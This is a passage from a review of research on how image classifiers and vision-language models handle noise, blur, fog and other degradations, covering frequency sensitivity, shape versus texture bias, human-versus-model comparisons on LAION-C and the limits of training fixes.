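Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered pictures to find out how much information each range of frequencies contains. With only low frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. With only high frequencies left, accuracy was above 50%, although the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people until Yin and colleagues rescaled the pixel values for print.

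Fine detail therefore contains enough information to identify many objects. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on it, because these classifiers were trained only on filtered pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 on pictures containing only high frequencies, without retraining them on such pictures. Even the best version classified only 9% correctly on average. These networks evidently need the lower frequencies too, but they can still use fine detail as well and lose accuracy when noise or blur damages it.

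Yin and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not penalize a network for relying on fragile details. They cite an experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel revealed the correct label. A network trained on these pictures did poorly on digits without the pixel. Similarly, fine texture in a photograph can help a network identify the object as long as the test pictures are as clear as the training pictures.

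### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a classifier is most sensitive to. Yin and colleagues make one by adding a single wave to each test picture:

x′ = x + r · v · U(i, j)

U(i, j) is a wave with one frequency and direction, scaled to a length of 1. The number v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The colour of each point (i, j) on a grid shows the classifier's error rate over many pictures for that wave. The lowest frequencies are at the centre.

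The ImageNet tests used waves with a norm of v = 15.7. If a wave of that norm is added to each colour channel of a 224-by-224 picture, a typical value changes by 15.7/224 = 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels out of 255. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. Some waves reduced its accuracy below 30%, and at v = 24 some reduced it below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. One fixed wave caused errors on most pictures, so an attacker wouldn't need a separate search for each picture.

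The heat maps also show why removing high frequencies is a poor defence against adversarial perturbations. Ordinary networks are sensitive at lower frequencies too, so an attacker can search there instead. This is a problem for several proposed defences, which compress pictures as JPEGs to remove the perturbation. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations made for an ordinary network had relatively more high-frequency content than photographs do. Perturbations that fooled an adversarially trained network had a mix of frequencies much closer to that of photographs.

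### Better with noise, worse in fog

Training on images with Gaussian noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues argue that both methods make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shading, which fog and low contrast disturb.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for a network whose input first passes through a filter that removes high frequencies.

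| Test pictures | Ordinary training (%) | Noise training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Low-frequency input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
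| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

The filter is the most direct evidence for this explanation. It produced the same pattern of gains under noise and losses in fog and low contrast, even though it was not designed to imitate noise. Motion blur fits the explanation less well, because noise training lowered accuracy on it.

Results on ImageNet were similar. Training ResNet-50 with noise raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70%, but lowered its accuracy in fog from 57% to 47% and its accuracy under low contrast from 44% to 36%.

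Yin and colleagues cite a larger drop from earlier work by Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, where adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. The ordinary network in the table averages only 82.3% across all contrast severities, so the two results probably come from different networks or different versions of the test.

Differences in clean accuracy also complicate the comparison. The adversarially trained network in the table has a lower average than the ordinary one under low contrast because it makes more errors on clean pictures. Lowering the contrast reduces its accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. Its weakness in fog does reflect lower robustness, since it loses about 15 points there and the ordinary network loses only 6. Noise training causes the clearest harm, with losses of 22 points in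 fog and 37 under low contrast.

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help in fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise whose strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. The network did become less sensitive to low-frequency waves in its heat map, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity:

| Fog severity | Ordinary training (%) | Fog-noise training (%) |
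|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs have little energy there, but that it needs the low ones. The noise was also an incomplete match for the fog. Fog weakens the scene's own light as well as covering it, while added noise leaves the scene's contrast intact. Two patterns with the same average strength at each frequency can also look quite different, because their waves can line up differently.

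The trade-off between accuracy under noise and accuracy in fog or low contrast can be avoided. AutoAugment, which trains a network on pictures altered in various ways, raised accuracy from 68% to 78% under shot noise, from 90% to 95% in fog and from 82% to 95% under low contrast. It did so even without its usual changes to brightness and contrast.

### Texture and shape

Dodge and Karam had suggested that blur might cause errors by removing the textures a network looks for. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the role of texture with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One example is a bear whose surface has the texture of clocks. A network that answers "bear" has followed the shape, and one that answers "clock" has followed the texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers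 among these two:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

According to Gavrikov and Keuper, people have an average shape bias of 0.96 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. The formula leaves out images for which the network gives neither the shape answer nor the texture answer. A network that gives 20 shape answers and 80 texture answers in 1,000 images therefore has the same shape bias as one that gives 200 and 800, though it recognises far less.

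Geirhos and colleagues also created Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs redrawn in artistic styles so that texture no longer helps predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained with these pictures had an mCE of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for one trained in the ordinary way. They argued that greater reliance on shape might improve robustness.

The lower mCE is evidence that training on stylized pictures helps, but it is weaker evidence about the role of shape. Stylization changes colours, edges and fine detail as well as texture, and exposure to more varied pictures may itself improve robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper cite another augmentation method that increased shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also disputes the original finding in its title.

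Texture is also not the same as high-frequency detail. Gavrikov and Keuper found that a network trained on Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary network, but kept less of its accuracy on low-frequency pictures (56%, compared with 63%). Across all their networks, the correlation between shape bias and performance on low-frequency pictures was only 0.66.

### A test across 48 networks

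Gavrikov and Keuper studied 48 networks that shared one design, ResNet-50, and differed only in their training. The training methods included augmentation, adversarial perturbations, stylized pictures and modern training recipes. They compared each network's biases with its accuracy on ordinary, corrupted, stylized and adversarially perturbed pictures. Many earlier studies had compared networks with different designs, or networks trained in only one way.

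Shape bias didn't explain robustness to corruption. Networks with more shape bias were generally less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, those that balanced shape and texture, with a shape bias of about 0.5, did best under attack. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately linked only to accuracy on sketches and artistic pictures, which lack the usual textures.

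The results for frequency were less expected. Networks that were more accurate on low-frequency images also tended to resist adversarial perturbations better, but across all the networks, low-frequency accuracy had no meaningful link to accuracy on corrupted images. Networks with some ability to classify high-frequency images tended to be more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, but beyond a certain level, accuracy stopped rising or fell. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that none of the biases they tested was enough on its own to predict how well a network handles new kinds of images.

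This is a strong objection to using shape bias or frequency bias as a general score of robustness, but a weaker one to the trade-off between noise and fog. Gavrikov and Keuper's robustness score averages many corruptions and includes naturally difficult photographs, so a gain under noise and a loss in fog can cancel out. Yin and colleagues looked at each corruption separately and changed the network's input directly with a filter. Their evidence still supports the limited claim that making a network ignore fine detail usually helps with noise and often with blur, but somewhat reduces accuracy in fog and low contrast.

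Correlations across trained networks also can't rule out that a bias has some causal effect. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge this and note that their adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another.

### How corruption changes embeddings

More recent work examines embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent whole pictures. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, turns both into embeddings that have length 1 as vectors. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest.

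Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, found that corruption makes CLIP's picture embeddings more alike. They measured the spread between classes and the spread within classes:

between = mean over classes of ‖z̄_c − z̄‖²

within = mean over classes of the average ‖z − z̄_c‖²

Here z is a picture's embedding, z̄_c is the average embedding for class c and z̄ is the average for all pictures. The spread between classes and the spread within classes both shrank as severity increased, for all 15 corruption types. Across 76 test conditions on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes of small pictures, the correlation with accuracy was 0.98 for the spread between classes and 0.86 for the spread within classes.

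Bao and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a simplified model of two classes. In this model, an embedding combines information about the class (μ), other picture content, a shift that the corruption adds equally to every picture (δ) and random noise. The spread between the classes is

between = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + a + s²‖δ‖² + s²b)

where s is the severity, a is the energy of the other content and b is the energy of the noise at s = 1. The embedding's total length is fixed, so whatever the corruption adds leaves a smaller share for the class. Suppose ‖μ‖² = 20, a = 60, ‖δ‖² = 15 and b = 5. The spread between classes falls from 0.25 at s = 0 to 0.125 at s = 2, and the spread within classes falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

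However, the shared shift δ reduces both spreads by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio. In the example, the ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.25 entirely because of the random noise. The shrinkage alone therefore doesn't prove that the classes have become harder to separate. A shared shift may still cause errors, because CLIP compares the shifted pictures with phrases whose embeddings haven't moved.

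Blur also affects CLIP differently depending on the design of its image network. Erol (2026) reports in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* that Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models and found large differences in blur sensitivity between designs.

### Traces of cameras and compression

Embeddings also retain differences in processing that people may not notice. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 image networks by training a simple linear classifier on the embeddings from each unchanged network. For the best networks trained on pictures and captions, a group that includes CLIP, the classifier identified which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Sharpening and resizing were similarly easy to detect.

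To look for traces of the camera, Ramos and colleagues used Flickr photographs with recorded camera details. They covered the central 95% of each picture to hide its content, because certain cameras might be more popular for certain subjects. A linear classifier could still pick the manufacturer from nine options with over 20% accuracy for every picture-and-caption network and over 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

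These traces can affect recognition. In one experiment, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture according to the most similar training pictures. For some networks, accuracy changed substantially when only the training pictures of the correct class, or only those of the wrong classes, had the same compression as the test picture. When all the training pictures had one compression level and the test picture had another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. A standard corruption test resembles this second setup, so it can miss the problem.

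Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. They gave each network one photograph and tested whether it could find the other photograph of the same scene among pictures of different scenes. Some networks almost always succeeded when the pictures of different scenes came from the other type of camera. When those pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, one of these networks succeeded less than 85% of the time, because it sometimes ranked one of them above the matching photograph.

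Networks trained without labels or captions showed the weakest effects. Their training usually involves strong changes to the images' colour, sharpness and framing, called augmentation, which may teach them to ignore such differences. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a picture-and-caption model with and without augmentation, and augmentation reduced the traces. They caution that they can't be certain of the cause in the large published models, partly because the training data are often private.

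## How large recent models and human observers compare on degraded images

In 2018, people recognised objects in distorted pictures far more accurately than neural networks did. The best models now match or beat people in a controlled laboratory test, but models and people make mistakes on different pictures, and the models' lead varies greatly with the type of distortion.

### Giving people and models the same task

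ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many dog breeds that few people can name, so comparing people and models on all of them would partly test knowledge of breeds. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues used 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) kept this format for a new test. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broader ones, and a network's score for "dog" was the average probability it gave to the dog classes. Summing the probabilities would favour broad classes with many members, because many tiny values can add up to a large total.

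The 19 participants were students with normal or corrected eyesight and no colour blindness. Each sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest, 65 cm from the screen. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Warm-up rounds used other distortions so that nobody could get used to the test distortions in advance. Participants could earn a small bonus for high accuracy.

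Two observers with the same accuracy can still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a and b are the two accuracies, pₒ is the share of pictures on which the observers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

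The measure ignores which wrong label each observer gives. Its maximum value is also low when the observers' accuracies differ widely. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 50%, they can agree on at most 55% of pictures. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.1. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore get a low κ regardless of how it works.

### The earlier human lead

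Li and colleagues cite the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues as evidence that people vastly outperformed the best networks at the time. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, published by Geirhos and another team in 2021, reported a narrower gap. That work also produced modelvshuman, a collection of human answers that other researchers still use.

The size of any such gap depends on how strongly the researchers distort the pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the modelvshuman data and found that in 11 of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, people did no better than chance. Averages that include those settings partly measure how observers guess. Xu and colleagues instead placed every setting on one scale, according to how much it reduced human accuracy:

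Δ = (l̄ − l̄₀) / s₀, with l = ln(a / (1 − a))

Here a is one participant's accuracy, l̄ is the average of l on distorted pictures, and l̄₀ and s₀ are its average and standard deviation on undistorted ones. If the average falls from 2.20 to 0.85 (a fall in accuracy from about 90% to 70%) and s₀ is 0.5, then Δ is −2.7. The models were typically more accurate than people on clear or barely distorted pictures, but people often did better under strong low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail as blur does.

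### Six artificial distortions

LAION is a very large collection of captioned images from the web, and many recent models were trained on it. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to contain distortions that are rare even in LAION. "Mosaic" replaces square tiles of the picture with small photographs of similar colour. "Glitched" shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels. "Vertical lines" redraws the picture in short strokes. "Checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. "Shapes" covers the picture with up to 1,000 geometric figures, and "stickers" covers it with up to 1,200 patches from other photographs.

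Each distortion has five strengths, from almost harmless to one at which either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. Applying every distortion at every strength to 273 photographs in each of the 16 classes gives 131,040 test pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on all of them, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000. The participants gave 11,400 answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

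| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
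| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

EVA-G's lead of 12 points over the best person comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions it averaged 57.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best person and 55.1% for the average person. Another model, EVA02-L, came closer to the best person on these three, with 53.6%, 58.2% and 78.2%.

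The "best person" is also a different person for different distortions. Each participant answered 600 questions, apparently 300 for each of two distortions, so only about six people saw any one distortion. A score of 58% on 300 pictures has a margin of error of almost 6 points, which is more than the difference between the best person and EVA02-L on mosaic, vertical lines or glitched pictures. People and the best models therefore seem about equal on these three distortions.

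Li and colleagues suggest that the models' large leads on shapes and stickers come from using whatever background remains visible. These distortions hide more than 60% of the object even at the mildest strength, and over 90% at the strongest. A strip of water makes "boat" a sensible guess, but a classifier that relies on it will fail on a boat in a garage. The checkerboard hides nothing, so the models' lead there is better evidence of robust vision.

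GPT-4o was more accurate than the average person but slightly less accurate than the best one. When it misclassified an image with stickers pasted on it, its answer often matched the content of the stickers instead of the picture beneath. Gemini mistook a fish for a dog at the mildest level of mosaic distortion and described a dog's head and front legs.

### Similar accuracy with different mistakes

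On LAION-C, the error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45, similar to what the 2021 study found for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

The low κ values are weaker evidence than they seem, because models like EVA-G are far more accurate than people on half the distortions, and that difference in accuracy alone limits how high κ can be. Only one participant saw each picture, so the LAION-C data also can't be used to measure how consistent two people are with each other.

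The older data do allow that comparison. For almost every model they tested, Xu and colleagues found that two people's errors coincided more than a person's and the model's. They also measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong label. They averaged the two measures, then divided the average for model-person pairs by the average for pairs of people. No model scored close to 1, which would mean that it agreed with people as well as they agree with each other.

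Models trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, the transformers resembled people more, and the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero for low-pass filtering and uniform noise. The two kinds of network were also trained differently, so the study can't establish whether architecture or training caused these differences.

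### Whether web-scale models have already seen noise and blur

ImageNet-C tested how networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clear photographs handled unfamiliar damage. Web-scale models score much higher on it, and when the test uses 16 broad classes, the scores of recent models have levelled off and differ little. These models may generalise better than older networks, or they may have learned from blurred and noisy pictures on the web, in which case ImageNet-C partly measures what was in their training data.

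Li and colleagues favour the second explanation. They searched LAION for terms related to ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two collections of embeddings. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. Models also do much worse on LAION-C, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it is less familiar.

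This last point is weak on its own, since a test can be hard because the distortions destroy information. To check, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 pictures with LAION-C's own distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after:

| Distortion | Strength 1, before (%) | Strength 3, before (%) | Strength 5, before (%) | Strength 5, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
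| Mosaic | 89.0 | 35.8 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 79.9 | 50.8 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 95.9 | 63.6 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Checkerboard | 99.7 | 95.1 | 56.6 | 92.5 |

Degraded images still contain plenty of information, at least for a model that has learned to use it. The experiment also shows how much exposure to a distortion can raise a model's score, which makes the worry about ImageNet-C plausible.

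None of this proves that exposure caused the high scores on ImageNet-C. The search shows that noisy and blurred pictures exist in LAION but not how common they are, and the distance is between whole collections, so it doesn't measure what any particular model was trained on. Li and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would train one model on the full web collection and another on a copy without the degraded pictures. They cite work that found overlap between LAION and test sets of unusual image styles, such as drawings, but a change of style is a different kind of change from added noise.

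Results on LAION-C support both sides. Models that do well on distortions that were probably absent from their training data must be generalising to some extent. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C scores was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs ranked in the same order on both. ImageNet-C is therefore still useful for judging which model is more robust.

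But some models may have been trained on something similar to the stickers. EVA and BEiT models learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, which probably helped. The four that Li and colleagues list scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while none of the other vision models in their main table exceeded 25%.

A model doesn't need to be trained on web images to reach a human-level average score. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1% on LAION-C, matching the average person. A vision transformer of similar size trained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%, though some of the difference may be because it divided images into larger patches.

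### How much more training data helps

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test pictures in six ways, including ImageNet-C's corruptions, colour changes, geometric masks and artistic styles. They call these alterations attacks, but ImageNet-C's corruptions aren't adversarial perturbations. For each model they calculated the share of correctly classified pictures that it got wrong after the change. The average over the six types followed

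share lost (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives a loss of 36.3% for 1.2 million training images and 22.8% for 22 billion. That is about 3 points less for each tenfold increase in data, compared with about 13 points less for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so neither figure isolates the effect of one factor.

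Individual models departed widely from the trend. DINOv2's largest version had the lowest loss, 10.3%. The SigLIP models came close but had learned from about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models were less robust than their amount of data would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of web data, but for a given CLIP design, more data almost always helped. The average covers much more than noise and blur, so the slope for those two could be quite different.

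Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people, who far outperformed most of the models, the opposite of the result with LAION-C's shapes. The participants sorted pictures into ten classes through a geometric mask, with no time limit. They stayed above 93% accuracy even when the mask was half opaque, while the accuracy of most of the models often fell sharply at the lightest setting. Some of the models had made errors especially often with this mask. The mask let the object show through, whereas LAION-C's shapes completely hide the parts they cover. With those shapes, EVA-G beat the average person by 47 points.

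### Vision-language models under noise and blur

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) includes results for two vision-language models on photographs of bird species degraded by Gaussian blur at three strengths and by salt-and-pepper noise on 5%, 10% or 15% of pixels. In the "linear" rows, a simple classifier names the species from the model's image features. In the "choice" rows, the model answers a multiple-choice question.

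| Model and task | Clean (%) | Blur 1 (%) | Blur 3 (%) | Blur 5 (%) | Noise 5% (%) | Noise 10% (%) | Noise 15% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, linear | 85.6 | 85.6 | 79.9 | 70.5 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, choice | 74.0 | 72.9 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3, linear | 69.4 | 68.9 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 67.3 | 61.7 | 56.3 |
| InternVL3, choice | 61.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 59.5 |

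The lightest blur has almost no effect, but losses grow quickly as the blur gets stronger. Under the strongest blur, InternVL3 loses 29 points on the linear task but only 6 on multiple choice, probably because choosing between a few names requires less detail than picking one species from the whole list. A model can therefore lose a lot of visual information while its score on a question-answering test falls only slightly. The question format also affects Qwen2.5-VL's results. On true-or-false questions about aircraft, the strongest blur lowered its accuracy from 89.56% to 61.69%, where guessing would give 50%.

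*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) uses a different measure for CLIP and related image networks, which is how often a list of possible classes includes the right one. The lists are meant to do so for 90% of pictures. Averaged over Gaussian noise, motion blur and JPEG compression, the share of lists that included the right class fell between severities 1 and 5 from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP, from 88.4% to 75.6% for OpenCLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the average list had grown to between 146 and 271 classes, and SigLIP's lists still left out the right one 47% of the time. These figures depend on how each model's confidence changes as well as on its accuracy, so they don't show that CLIP classifies noisy pictures best.

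Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran a broader test, *VLM-RobustBench*, on 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They applied 42 corruptions at three severities, along with seven simple changes such as flipping the picture. They also asked the questions without any picture, because a model can sometimes answer from the wording alone. Having the picture raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on the question set MMBench. It raised accuracy by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects, so even a ruined picture can't lower accuracy much on that set.

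Most mild corruptions had little effect on MMBench scores. The average loss was less than 1 point at low severity and about 4.5 points at high severity, but a few corruptions did far more damage. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1. Strong zoom blur lowered scores by about 11.5 points on average, and one resampling operation lowered them by up to 34. Scores fell by only 1.6 points when the picture was heavily darkened, but by 8.1 under mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels.

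Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for these models. They suspect that scrambling and resampling disturb the small patches into which the image networks divide a picture. The comparison between glass blur and darkening supports their conclusion. However, glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high, which may reflect the researchers' settings for each level as much as anything in the models.

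Erol blurred 100 pictures that two compact models had both classified correctly, and each model then got three wrong. With so few errors, the equal result could easily be due to chance.

Recognising the type of damage in an image is a separate skill from recognising the object. *DistortBench* (2026) tested whether people and vision-language models could name the type of distortion. People identified Gaussian blur every time but white noise only 37.5% of the time. They recognised the overly smooth look of a denoised picture 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. The human figures for individual distortions are rough because they come from only 256 pictures spread over 27 distortions.

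In *DistortBench*, people named the damage but not the object. Saxena and colleagues compared models only with each other, and those models were fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters. Neither test therefore updates LAION-C's comparison of people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024 and have much newer successors.

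## What training and adaptation methods repair, and what they do not

A degradation can destroy the information that identifies an object, or leave that information in the image in a form the classifier doesn't use. Better training and adaptation can recover only the accuracy lost in the second way.

### Destroyed and unused information

Suppose software shrinks a picture by replacing each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. A block with a dark left column (0) and a bright right column (200) averages 100, and so does a block with a dark top row and a bright bottom row. Fine vertical and horizontal stripes therefore become the same flat grey. If the direction of the stripes is the only difference between two equally common classes, no classifier can be more than 50% accurate on the shrunken pictures. A restoration program can add stripes back, but it has to guess their direction.

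The highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on degraded pictures x′ is

A* = mean over x′ of max over y of P(y | x′)

where P(y | x′) is the probability that y is the correct label, given the degraded picture. Processing the picture with some function g can't raise this limit, because g can make different pictures identical but can't tell identical pictures apart. It may still help a particular classifier, by turning the remaining information into a form that the classifier can use.

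Noise often destroys less information than it appears to. If two known and equally likely pictures are a distance D apart, the best possible accuracy at telling them apart under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is Φ(D/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 25, a difference of 25 brightness levels in one pixel gives an accuracy of 69%. The same difference in 100 pixels gives D = 250 and an accuracy above 99.999%, because the evidence adds up across pixels. Recognising a new photograph is much harder, because its exact appearance isn't known in advance.

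Nobody can calculate A* for photographs, but the accuracy of a network trained on pictures with the same degradation gives a lower limit. Yin and colleagues found that shot noise reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 28.6 points, and that training with the similar Gaussian noise recovered 24.6 of them. Destroyed information therefore accounted for at most 4 points of the loss.

A network's accuracy after training on a distortion can be far below what the information left in the images would allow. After training on the LAION-C distortions, the transformer that Li and colleagues tested reached 90% accuracy on the strongest vertical lines but only 48% on the strongest mosaic. The mosaic may have destroyed more information, or the network may not have learned to use what was left.

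### Training on matched pictures

According to *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016), much of the accuracy loss under blur comes from training only on sharp pictures. Three more training passes through a mix of blurred and sharp pictures recovered most of the loss, and the network still did well on sharp pictures.

Damaging a small share of the training pictures can provide most of the gain in robustness to that damage. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur in 0% to 100% of the training pictures, repeating each experiment ten times. The loss on fully degraded test pictures dropped steeply once 5% to 10% of the training pictures had the same damage, then changed little as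 the share increased further. The loss on clean pictures generally rose with the share of damaged training pictures, especially when the damage was strong.

Even when the training and test noise matched, the loss remained higher under the strongest Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) than under weaker noise. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that such strong noise constrains the network too much. The loss could also be higher because the noise destroys information in the image, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

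### What a network can learn from almost ruined pictures

A network can also learn from training pictures that people can barely recognise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) gave each training pixel a probability p of being replaced by a random brightness and left the labels correct. They used three sets of small greyscale pictures (handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing) and a small network without convolutions. With p = 0.8, the network still classified about 70% or more of the clean test pictures correctly in all three sets, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

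The explanation is that random noise averages out over many pictures. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 0.9 in one class and 0.1 in another. When random values with an average of 0.5 replace 80% of the pixels, the class averages become

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42

In a single picture, the noise hides this difference of 0.16. With 5,000 pictures per class, the uncertainty in each average is about 0.005, so the difference is easy to detect.

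For very wide networks and very heavy noise, Tahmassebpur and colleagues proved that the network's scores approach a simple rule plus random error. The rule chooses the class i with the largest value of

Σₖ xₖ · (mᵢₖ − mₖ)

where xₖ is pixel k of the test picture, mᵢₖ is that pixel's average in the clean training pictures of class i, and mₖ is its average over all classes. The network thus compares the test picture with the average picture of each class, although it never received a clean example. The strength of this signal relative to the random error grows as (1 − p)·√(dn), where d is the number of pixels and n is the number of training pictures per class. Four times as many pictures can therefore make up for halving the share of intact pixels.

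This averaging helps with damaged training pictures, but not with a damaged test picture, because the classifier has only one copy of it. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test digits, accuracy for a given level of test corruption was highest when the training corruption was about as strong. But for any given training set, cleaner test pictures always gave higher accuracy. Matching the training corruption to the test corruption helps the classifier use information it would otherwise miss, but doesn't undo the damage to the test picture.

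The result may not extend far beyond simple pictures. Digits are centred and similar in shape, so the average image of each class is recognisable, but the average of 1,000 photographs of dogs in different positions is mostly a blur.

### Augmentation with Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise augmentation adds a new noise pattern to each training picture every time the network trains on it, clips the pixel values to the allowed range and keeps the original label. Because the noise is different each time, the network can't rely on memorising a particular noisy picture.

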